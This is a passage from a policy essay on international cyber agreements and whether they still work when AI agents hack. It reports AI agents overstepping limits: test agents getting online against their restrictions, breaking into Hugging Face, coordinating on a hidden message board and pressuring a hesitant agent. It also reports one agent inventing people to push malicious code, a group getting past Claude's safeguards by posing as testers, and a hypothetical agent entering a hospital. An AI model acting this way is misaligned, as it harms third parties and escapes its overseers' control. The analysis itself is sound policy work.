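About four-fifths of the fall from the April 2014 level had therefore happened by August 2015, the month before the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and calls the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years.

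The chart mainly covers the networks of FireEye's own customers. FireEye must also have counted each intrusion in every month it lasted, because 60 new ones a month would have passed 262 within five months. The line could therefore have fallen partly because companies removed old intruders, not only because fewer new ones got in.

By Chua's estimates, intrusions fell by 57 per cent from December 2014 to August 2015, and by 70 per cent from September 2015 to May 2016. The monthly numbers also became much steadier. He concludes that the agreement accelerated and stabilised a decline that had already begun.

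This is weak evidence of acceleration. The first fall was about 20 intrusions and the second about seven, so a few that FireEye missed could reverse the comparison. Numbers close to zero also have little room to change. A better argument for the agreement is that the numbers stayed low. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the dip just before Xi's visit to avoid bad publicity. If that had been the only purpose, the hackers could have resumed in October, but eight months later the count was lower still.

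#### Rival explanations for the fall

The American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 fits the start of the decline best. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* links the two and notes a second plunge in July 2015, after Obama signed an order in April giving himself the power to impose sanctions for hacking. Press reports that his officials were preparing to use this power against China came at the end of August, too late to explain the July plunge, although Chinese officials may have heard sooner.

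The charges may have moved the hacking to the civilian Ministry of State Security more than they reduced it. The Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry* summarises reporting from late 2015 that the ministry was still stealing commercial secrets on a significant scale.

Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. Some of them worked for hire on the side, and some groups stole from Chinese companies as well as American ones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, which presents FireEye's view in 2017. On this account, China "agreed to stop doing operations that it didn't want to continue anyway", and the agreement merely "locked in a trend". Mike Oppenheim, a FireEye manager, told FCW that merging the army's hacking units might have caused an "administrative lull".

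The dates only partly support this. Xi announced his anti-corruption campaign in January 2013, more than a year before the decline. The army put its cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline. That merger came too late to have caused the drop, though it could help explain why the numbers stayed low.

Another possibility is that the hackers got better at hiding. FireEye saw no coordinated change in their methods, and one group that broke into chemical companies used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. But FireEye could check only the groups it could still see, so it couldn't have told a group that had learned to hide completely from one that had stopped.

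Some hackers also seem to have changed targets. Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks increased elsewhere, particularly in South-East Asia, as they fell in the United States. FireEye describes one group that seems to have stopped attacking American victims after 2014 and moved on to organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers to reach them. A group in an administrative lull would not have stayed this active, so somebody had probably decided that American companies were no longer worth attacking.

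Most likely, the indictments and Xi's reforms started the decline, the threat of sanctions pushed it further, and the agreement helped keep the numbers down for a year or two. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

It was hard to tell whether Chinese intrusions broke the 2015 pledge. Thirteen Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected an American technology company's files on navigation software. Another prepared to take a European consultancy's files on technology used in US military projects. Whether either intrusion broke the pledge depended on who received the files, which the security company FireEye could not see.

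#### The return of commercial hacking

In July 2018, almost three years after the agreement, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* still put Chinese hacking at "lower volumes than existed before" the commitments of September 2015. According to the report, most known Chinese operations against American industry targeted defence contractors with security clearances, or technology and communications firms that serve governments and companies worldwide. Some press coverage presented the report as a warning that commercial theft was growing despite the agreement, a reading that Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* calls "at least somewhat misleading".

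But the theft of trade secrets continued. In November 2017 US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, although private researchers had linked the company to the Ministry of State Security. In 2018 several security companies reported new Chinese attacks on American firms. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement.

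The Justice Department made the same accusation in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10. The group allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated China's 2015 commitment. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the UK government accused "elements of the Chinese government" of breaking the parallel promise to Britain. The victims included mining and packaging companies, which are hard to explain as military targets. China denied the charges, and no court has tested them.

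More indictments followed in July 2020, when prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing trade secrets for more than a decade, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the ministry. A year later they charged three officers of the ministry's Hainan branch and a hacker who worked with them over thefts from companies and universities between 2011 and 2018.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win credit for a shift it was already planning from noisy army hackers to more skilled ones at the ministry. Or it may have seen no reason to keep the promise once Trump began restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs.

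The dates fit the first explanation better. Prosecutors say that the Boyusec hacking ran from 2011 to May 2017 and that APT10's campaign against service companies began in 2014, so both continued through the agreement. The first tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect only in 2018. But total hacking could still have fallen while a few long-running campaigns continued, and worsening relations could have increased whatever hacking was left.

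Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, adds that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal one to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Chinese ministers did repeat it to Trump's officials in October 2017, but that doesn't show that China kept it. Burke also notes that Obama and Xi never defined the boundary between commercial and national security espionage. Many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders may consider stealing them a matter of national security. The Trump administration made that argument easier to make by treating economic security as part of national security.

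The penalty had also weakened. By 2018 the United States usually responded to commercial hacking by charging individuals who would probably never appear in an American court, rather than by threatening sanctions as it had before. Segal and Laskai were still urging Washington to sanction the companies that benefited from the hacking.

### What happened when governments used hotlines

A hotline doesn't forbid anything, so the test is whether anyone answers and whether the conversation helps.

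The first known use of the cyber hotline that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 came during the 2016 US presidential election, after Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and probed state election systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least five direct American warnings to Russia. Obama delivered one to Putin in person at a summit in China on 5 September, and the White House considered the message delivered at that point. Susan Rice, his national security adviser, saw the hotline mainly as a way to answer Russia's frequent complaint that the United States was not using official channels.

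The Americans sent the hotline warning through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange emails and attachments. NBC Philadelphia reports that part of it went out on 31 October, eight days before the vote. In it, the Americans told Moscow that international law, "including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace". The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The Americans supplied technical details of the hacking. The Russians denied any connection to the hacking and said they had been victims of some of the same activity.

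Rice believes that Russia could have done more on election day but chose not to, which would mean that the warnings had "some effect", though she admits that nobody can be certain. If she is right, all the warnings share the credit, because the hotline message repeated one that Obama had already given Putin. WikiLeaks still went on publishing stolen emails until the election. Both governments sent messages over the hotline, but it could not make the Russians admit to something they had done on purpose.

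After an accident, a truthful call should help both sides, provided the other side answers. The evidence on whether China would answer is discouraging, though it comes from military rather than cyber incidents.

- In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, according to War on the Rocks.
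- In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023). Military officials spoke about 24 hours later.
- In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. The two defence ministries do not seem to have used their telephone link.
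- In August 2022, when the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the country's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart.
- In February 2023 China refused a call from Austin after the United States shot down a suspected spy balloon. Its defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to The Standard's *'It just rang'*.

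The last refusal was clearly deliberate, and some of the others probably were too. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, explains that Beijing may see taking a call in a crisis as losing the initiative or giving in too early, especially if it blames Washington for the crisis. The military arrangement that Fortune describes also allows delay, since it gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond.

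Chinese officers do sometimes take calls. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. He told the Chinese general that the United States was not planning one. Those calls offered reassurance, while Austin's came just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. This gives some hope for the AI incident channel, since the first call on it might well be to admit that an American system had gone wrong, although a Chinese official would have to answer before learning that.

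### The ransomware talks of 2021 and 2022

In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide locked files at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for five days, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Three weeks later another gang, REvil, stopped work at plants belonging to JBS, the world's largest meat producer. Both gangs consisted mainly of Russian speakers, and American officials believed they operated largely from Russia, where the police rarely pursued hackers who stole only from foreigners.

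Joe Biden raised the attacks with Putin at their summit in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits. The list followed the American government's own definition of critical infrastructure, from energy and water to food, health care and finance. It also included "commercial facilities", such as shopping centres and casinos, so it covered most of the targets a gang might attack. The two leaders agreed that experts should discuss the subject, but Putin is not known to have accepted the list.

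The gangs kept attacking. On 2 July REvil used a flaw in software made by Kaseya, an American company, to lock files at up to 1,500 businesses around the world. Biden called Putin a week later and said publicly that the United States might disable the gang's servers if Russia did nothing. REvil's websites went offline within days, though neither government explained why, and came back in September. That month another gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa, although food was on the list, and the FBI's deputy director said he saw no indication that Russia had cracked down.

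In October, American agencies and their partners broke into REvil's servers without waiting for Moscow to act, and forced the gang offline again. The next month, prosecutors announced charges against two alleged members, one of whom Polish police had already arrested at Washington's request.

Meanwhile, the talks between the White House and Russia's Security Council continued, and American officials passed on names. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 expensive cars. It said it had acted at the request of the American authorities. A senior US official said one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

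Russia's arrest of members of the ransomware group REvil was the clearest result that any cyber talks between Moscow and Washington had produced, but Moscow's motives are open to doubt. More than 100,000 Russian troops were on Ukraine's border at the time, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the arrests. Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose by imposing sanctions over Ukraine. A simpler explanation is that REvil had become useless, since its servers were compromised and some of its members were under indictment abroad.

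Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a Russian official said the Americans had closed the channel. The prosecutions continued without American evidence and narrowed to offences involving payment cards and malware. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. Four others pleaded guilty in 2025, and the court released them because they had already served their time.

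The talks had little visible effect on ransomware as a whole. Ransom payments fell by about 40 per cent in 2022, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, but passed $1 billion in 2023. The war in Ukraine could explain the 2022 fall as well as the talks could. It split gangs with both Russian and Ukrainian members, and sanctions made it riskier for victims to pay.

### Attacks on infrastructure since the UN norm

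The General Assembly endorsed the UN norm against unlawful damage to critical infrastructure on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They took control of operators' computers at three power companies, opened the circuit breakers remotely, wiped machines and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored the power within about six hours by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

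A year later, malicious software opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks and others. Russia denies responsibility.

If the prosecutors are right, both attacks breached the norm, because the hackers meant to stop a public service and succeeded. The attacks also broke international law, whether or not Russia and Ukraine were already at war. If they were at peace, Russia was interfering by force in its neighbour's territory. If the fighting in eastern Ukraine already amounted to a war, the laws of war protected civilian power supplies unless they served a military purpose.

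Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine makes the legal question harder. Ukraine stopped another attack on its grid that April, but in October the same group of Russian hackers caused a power cut while Russian missiles were hitting power stations. The United States has described the UN norms as rules for peacetime, and an army may lawfully attack some power facilities in a war. But the International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders on suspicion that the missile campaign targeted civilian objects, and a cyberattack that cut off power to the same civilians would be no more lawful than the missile strikes.

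Salt Typhoon, the Chinese operation inside American telephone companies, did not breach the norm, because the norm doesn't forbid espionage. The hackers took records of huge numbers of calls and listened in on some politicians and officials, but they did not disrupt phone service.

Volt Typhoon fits neither category well. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that this group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies and stayed in some for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt the United States in a crisis, because its targets and methods did not look like those of ordinary spies. China denies involvement. No disruption is publicly known, so the norm as worded remains unbroken, although the operation makes sense mainly as preparation for breaking it. Similarly, the New York Times reported in 2019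 that American hackers had planted potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

None of the United States, China and Russia is publicly known to have used hacking to cause a blackout in either of the others. Fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the norm does. Each of the three could respond with a similar attack or with missiles, whereas Ukraine had little with which to threaten Moscow in 2015.

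### When promises seem to have worked

The trade-secrets pledge and the ransomware talks came closest to changing what a rival did. Both dealt with something fairly specific. China promised to stop one kind of theft, and Russia made arrests after American officials had moved from listing 16 sectors to naming particular suspects. An American president backed each request with a threat, of sanctions in 2015 and of action against the gangs' servers in 2021. The leaders also handled the matter themselves, so officials on the other side knew it would come up at the next summit or phone call.

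The UN norm, by contrast, is broad, breaking it carries no agreed penalty, and no president had made a summit depend on it. The United States took almost five years to charge anyone with the attack on Ukraine's power grid.

There were only two partial successes, and neither required much of a concession. Xi already wanted more control over his army's hackers, and Putin gave up criminals who had stopped being useful. Nothing in the record suggests that the same pressure would make either leader give up an operation he valued, such as China's Volt Typhoon.

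The results didn't last either. Russian cooperation ended eight months after the Geneva summit. Chinese restraint was fading about two years after the Rose Garden announcement, by which time Obama had left office and his threat of sanctions no longer applied.

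## Do the agreements still work when AI does the hacking?

Both partial successes of the past decade involved people a leader could order to stop. Xi could rein in the army's hackers, and Putin could have a ransomware gang arrested. Neither leader can order an AI agent to stop if it strays into a foreign network during a test, and even its developer may not know where it is.

Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, reports that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list for Xi's visit in September. That phrase covers two different things. A government can tell an AI agent to break into a network, or an agent can do so without instructions from anyone. The existing agreements cope fairly well with ordered attacks and badly with unordered ones, because the people who drafted them took five things for granted:

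- a state, or someone working for it, carried out the act
- a person intended it
- the target belongs to a recognisable category, such as a power grid or a company's trade secrets
- officials have time to call each other
- governments control those who can do serious harm

### When a government gives the order

The best-documented case of a state using AI to carry out hacking comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic caught a group using its model Claude to break into organisations abroad, and concluded that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial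 institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defences.

People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the agreements apply as they did before. A government that sends an AI agent into a network has conducted the operation, just as if its officers had typed the commands. The 2015 pledge concerns the government's purpose, so the story that the hackers told Claude makes no difference. Whether the campaign broke the pledge depends on who was meant to receive the files, as with the intrusions that FireEye studied.

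Such operations are probably becoming more common. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an unnamed Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject.

Broad orders are harder to judge. Suppose a commander tells an agent to slow a rival's troop movements, and the agent shuts down a regional power company that also supplies hospitals. The commander intended some damage but did not choose the power company, so his government could say it never intended to harm a public service. The wording of the UN norm on critical infrastructure doesn't rule out this excuse, but other states have good reason to reject it, because accepting it would let any government escape the norm by giving vaguer orders.

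### When nobody gives the order

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Some could not solve their tasks, got online and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face to look for the answers there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

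The agents gave orders to one another. They had set up a message board that their developers did not know they were using, and they used it to divide up the work. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". When another hesitated to run code on real systems, a fellow agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. An investigator reading those messages would find what looks like a chain of command made up only of AI agents.

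AISI's incident the same month raises a different problem, because AISI is part of the British government. Its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to vouch for the code and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected it. Nobody at AISI had intended any of this, but they hadn't told the agents not to do it because the need for such instructions hadn't been clear.

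Both incidents involved hacking without the intent that the drafters expected to accompany it. In the OpenAI incident, no state or person meant to attack Hugging Face. In the AISI incident, a state body was running the agent, so the agent's actions would be easier to treat as Britain's own under the law of state responsibility, but the intent was still missing.

Neither target fits neatly into a protected category. Hugging Face might count as critical infrastructure under the American list of 16 sectors, which includes information technology, but another government could disagree. The open-source project is even harder to classify because nobody could have known in advance who the victims would be. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the victims would have been whoever installed it, perhaps a bank in one country and a clinic in another.

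According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Newer models do not necessarily behave better. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

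### "Knowingly" and "intentionally"

An act that nobody ordered mostly escapes the 2015 pledge and the UN norms because of a few words about states of mind.

In the US-China pledge, each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge would not be broken if a government's AI agent stole a drug company's research because it expected to find the answer to a test there, since neither the agent nor anyone else intended to give a company an advantage. If someone did have that intent, the government could not excuse itself by saying it did not know about the theft, because "knowingly" applies only to support.

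The same wording contains a second loophole. If officials discovered the stolen research on their servers a week later and passed it to a manufacturer, the manufacturer would get the advantage that the pledge was meant to prevent. But the government could argue that it had kept its word, because nobody had formed the intent to provide that advantage until after the theft.

The UN norm on critical infrastructure is slightly more open to interpretation. States should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use. "Intentionally" most naturally applies to both verbs, but the grammar also allows a reading in which only damage must be intentional, and impairing a public service counts even if unintended. The activity must still break international law, but some rules of international law don't require a particular intention.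 Under the second reading, a government might therefore breach the norm through an agent it had lost control of, though an accused government would insist on the first reading.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what this meant, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within a week. A state knows things through its officials, and nobody at OpenAI was one. If a company's leaders can miss what their own staff have seen, government officials are even less likely to know about it.

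National legal systems have terms for people who cause harm without meaning to, such as "reckless" and "negligent", but the pledge and the norm on infrastructure do not. OpenAI and AISI both chose to reduce safeguards, and after July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim that it did not foresee that an agent might stray. But knowing that agents sometimes stray is different from knowing that one is inside a particular hospital. Under the current texts, a government that does not monitor its laboratories has a better defence than one that monitors them closely.

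### Whether a duty of care fills the gap

International law has a rule for harm that a state did not cause but could have stopped. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court found that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

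This duty suits AI accidents better than a ban on attacks does, because it applies whether or not anyone intended the harm. The UN norm on territory is based on the same idea. Under the 2021 guidance, a state should act against harmful activity it knows about. It should also acknowledge a complaint, but doing so does not mean it accepts that the complaint is correct.

But the norm is narrower than the court's rule. It concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which in legal usage only states commit. If a private company's AI agent gets into computers abroad with no state behind it, a lawyer reading the norm strictly could argue that no such act has taken place. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them on computer networks. France and the Netherlands treat it as law, while the United States and Britain have not accepted that it is.

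The duty also begins only once a government knows, or must have known. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines because it kept a close watch on the strait where they lay. No government watches a company's test servers that closely. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. If Hugging Face had been in a rival country, the American duty to stop the attack would have begun about a week after most of the damage was done.

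A duty based on territory also doesn't always fall on the people who can help. An open-weight model may come from a Chinese laboratory, run on rented servers in Brazil and attack a company in Texas. The duty would fall on Brazil, which had nothing to do with building the model. A duty of care therefore fills part of the gap. It gives a government a reason to act once an accident has begun, but does little to prevent one.

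### Time to call

The test results that AISI published in December give some idea of how much time there would be to use a hotline. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was 15.4 hours. The median for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test network as having stronger security controls than the one in an earlier test and no deliberately planted way in.

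Diplomatic channels are slower. The UN Secretariat allows 24 hours for an answer to a test message, and the American and Chinese militaries have allowed each other 48 hours or more. At its median speed, GPT-6 Astra would still have been working when a UN contact replied within the deadline, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished. AISI had nobody watching its network, though, and real defenders might have slowed both models down or caught them.

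In the Hugging Face case, however, the slow part was working out what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. An alarm went off at OpenAI on the 19th, staff linked it to the break-in on the 20th, and the company went public on the 21st. Both companies had good reason to talk and could easily reach each other. Had they been rival governments, one would have spent those five days as the publicly known victim of an attack while the other sincerely denied any involvement.

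In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that Cold War crises ended peacefully partly because rivals communicated directly and took hours to make decisions. They expect AI to shorten that time. But a state hacked by an AI agent does not have to retaliate as quickly as the agent acts. A call between the two governments may therefore prevent a reprisal even if it comes too late to stop the intrusion, and the reprisal would usually be worse.

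### Who can do serious harm

Governments never fully controlled the people who could do serious harm on networks, as the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline showed, and AI is weakening that control further. AISI's July study of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A joint British and American test the same month found that a third Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models.

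If the same gap held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough. AISI warned that its figures do not show whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made after February 2026, and its simulated networks lacked active defenders. Still, a government negotiating today should expect criminals to have such a model while any agreement is still in force.

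Closed models are not entirely under control either. Attackers buy access to them from illegal resellers, according to an NCSC warning that Martin reports. A government can arrest a reseller on its own territory, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

It might not want to. GLM-5.2 is also the model that Hugging Face used to defend itself, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. A promise by Beijing to keep such models from foreigners would have denied GLM-5.2 to Hugging Face as well as to criminals.

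### A hypothetical: an AI agent in a hospital

The following case is invented. At 10 p.m. on a Friday in California, an American company is testing an unreleased agent on a simulated hospital network. The agent gets stuck, finds a way onto the internet and enters a real hospital's network because the hospital uses similar software. The hospital is in Chengdu, where it is 2 p.m. on Saturday. Nobody at the company notices.

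In this first hour, the United States has no obligations under the agreements. No government has acted, and patient records are not trade secrets, so the 2015 pledge does not apply. The UN norm on critical infrastructure does not apply either, because nobody intends any damage and none has occurred. The two cybercrime conventions cover only intentional break-ins. The only relevant obligation is on China, which under another UN norm should have protected the hospital.

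Three hours in, the agent is sending so many requests that the hospital's records system fails. Something similar happened in July, when agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services. Doctors in Chengdu can no longer see test results and ambulances go elsewhere, so a service to the public has now stopped. This still doesn't breach the UN norm on its natural reading, but it might on the looser reading if a state were responsible. The hospital calls the police and China's national computer emergency team.

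By the sixth hour, Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to an American cloud company. To Beijing, this looks like an American attack on a hospital. The UN norm on incidents now matters most, because it calls for China to consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution before reacting. It doesn't indicate how long China should wait while patients are at risk.

China can ask for help by writing to the American contact in the UN directory or by requesting assistance under the 2015 agreement, which entitles it to a timely response. The hotline for following up on such requests is dormant. The AI incident channel is not open, and it would not help yet if it were, because the two governments have described it as a way for each to warn the other about its own models, and the US government does not know there is anything to warn about.

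An American official reads China's message in the tenth hour, late on Saturday morning in Washington. The United States now knows about the activity, so its duties begin. It should acknowledge the message, take reasonable steps to end the activity and respond to an appropriate request to reduce the harm. The norm on such requests refers to "malicious" activity. Lawyers could argue about whether a lost agent is malicious, but an official who wanted to help would not need to settle that. No agreement sets a deadline for these steps, and how quickly the cloud company can reveal its customer's name depends on American law.

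In the fourteenth hour, the cloud company reaches the developer, and an engineer shuts the agent down. The developer now understands the incident better than either government does. None of the agreements requires the developer to tell Washington, or Washington to tell Beijing, that an AI agent was responsible. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report only a short list of serious events, and only when these occur outside "structured testing". The developer might not have to report this incident, because the agent was in a test.

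By the eighteenth hour, some officials in Beijing want to retaliate. International law lets a state take countermeasures only against another state that is responsible for a wrongful act, and China cannot yet prove that responsibility. Washington could help most by calling to explain, and it could use the AI incident channel if that were open. But the two governments have not published any rule requiring such a warning.

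Thirty hours after the break-in, the company's engineers send China a record of what the agent did, and the hospital restores its system from a backup. The UN norm on requests for assistance covers this help. The agreements do not settle who must delete the copied patient records, whether China may question the engineers, or who compensates the family of a patient who died in a diverted ambulance. No cybercrime treaty in force includes both countries.

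The gaps depend on the details of the incident. If an American government body had run the test, Washington could not call it a private matter and might owe China reparation if the intrusion broke international law. If the hospital were in Russia, Moscow could send an inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, provided both sides still accepted cyber messages there. If a student in a third country had directed an altered Chinese open-weight model to hack an American hospital, Beijing would have no record of the incident and no customer to cut off. Washington would have to find the right official in the student's country, which may not be among the 120 or so countries in the UN directory.

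In the main version, almost all of the United States' obligations begin at the tenth hour, and only because China sent a message. The system relies on the victim to raise the alarm, which can work between friendly states, but here it requires China to ask for help from the country it suspects of attacking it.

### What AI makes easier

AI can also help the agreements work, for example by speeding up attribution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun this reconstruction, with the help of open-source models, before the two companies were in contact.

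Agents also leave unusual evidence. OpenAI's agents recorded their reasoning as they worked, whereas human hackers rarely write down why they chose a target. Anthropic could investigate the Chinese campaign from the attackers' side because the hackers were using its service. If more states hack with commercial models, developers may be able to identify them faster than intelligence agencies can. But a careful state will run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer can monitor how it is used.

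Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI also lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But Horne also expects a large rise in incidents, because attackers can find the same flaws. The NCSC's Dave Chismon observes that an attacker's tool can detect immediately whether it has succeeded, while a defender often has no clear sign that a fix has worked.

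The best argument for the existing agreements is that people still order most state hacking. Officers in Moscow, Beijing and Washington decide whom to spy on and what to sabotage, and the NCSC does not expect AI to change their goals much. An agreement that restricts those goals is still worth having, even if the operations run faster. AI has hacked without orders in perhaps a few dozen cases so far, in tests that few organisations can run, and the known damage is small. These cases matter because the next one may happen in a hospital, and nobody has agreed what to do about it.

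### Which clauses hold

The table separates acts that a government or a criminal ordered from acts that nobody ordered.

| Clause | Someone ordered the act | Nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial cyber espionage (US-China 2015, G20) | Holds | Fails: nobody intends to help a company |
| Timely help with investigations (US-China 2015) | Weakens: the operation may be over before an answer arrives | Holds in wording, but the hotline is dormant |
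| No intentional damage to critical infrastructure (UN norm) | Holds; weakens if the order was broad | Fails on the natural reading |
| No knowing use of territory for wrongful acts (UN norm) | Holds once the government knows | Weakens: begins late, and may not cover a private accident |
| Response to requests for help (UN norm) | Weakens: no deadline | Weakens: no deadline, and the activity may not be "malicious" |
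| Weighing all the facts after an incident (UN norm) | Holds | Holds, and matters more than before |
| Protection of one's own infrastructure (UN norm) | Holds | Holds |
| Ban on computer attacks (Russia-China 2015) | Holds | Weakens: an attack must be deliberate, but "unauthorised interference" need not be |
| Criminal offences (Budapest and Hanoi conventions) | Holds for criminals whom a party can reach | Fails: the offences require intent |
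| UN points of contact directory | Weakens: the accused can simply deny it | Holds if the contact can reach the developer |
| Formal inquiries (US-Russia 2013) | Weakens: the accused can simply deny it | Holds in design, but the cyber role is dormant |
| AI incident channel (US-China 2026) | Fails: no government warns of its own attack | Holds in design, but is not known to be open |

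## Can rivals check that a promise is being kept?

Even a clause that covers AI well is of little use if neither side can tell whether the other is obeying it. Sceptics think rivals usually cannot tell, and they have a strong case on hacking tools. Their case is weaker on AI, because training a leading model takes buildings full of chips, which are harder to hide than hacking tools. It is weaker still on promises whose breach the victim would notice anyway.

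### Why hacking tools are so hard to inspect

Satellites can count missile silos, but a hacking tool is a file that an officer can copy in a second and delete before an inspector arrives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* divides verification into measuring a state's arsenal and then checking that the state keeps to its limit. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a government would have to open all its networks to inspectors, which none would accept.

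Inspection could also ruin a cyber weapon, which doesn't happen when inspectors count warheads. Many cyber weapons depend on a flaw that the maker of the target software doesn't know about. Once a rival's inspector has seen such a weapon, the rival can repair the flaw in its own systems and exploit it elsewhere.

Even an inspector with full access would struggle to tell sabotage tools from spying tools, because both break into systems in the same way. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* concludes that a limit on destructive tools would also limit espionage, which no state is likely to accept.

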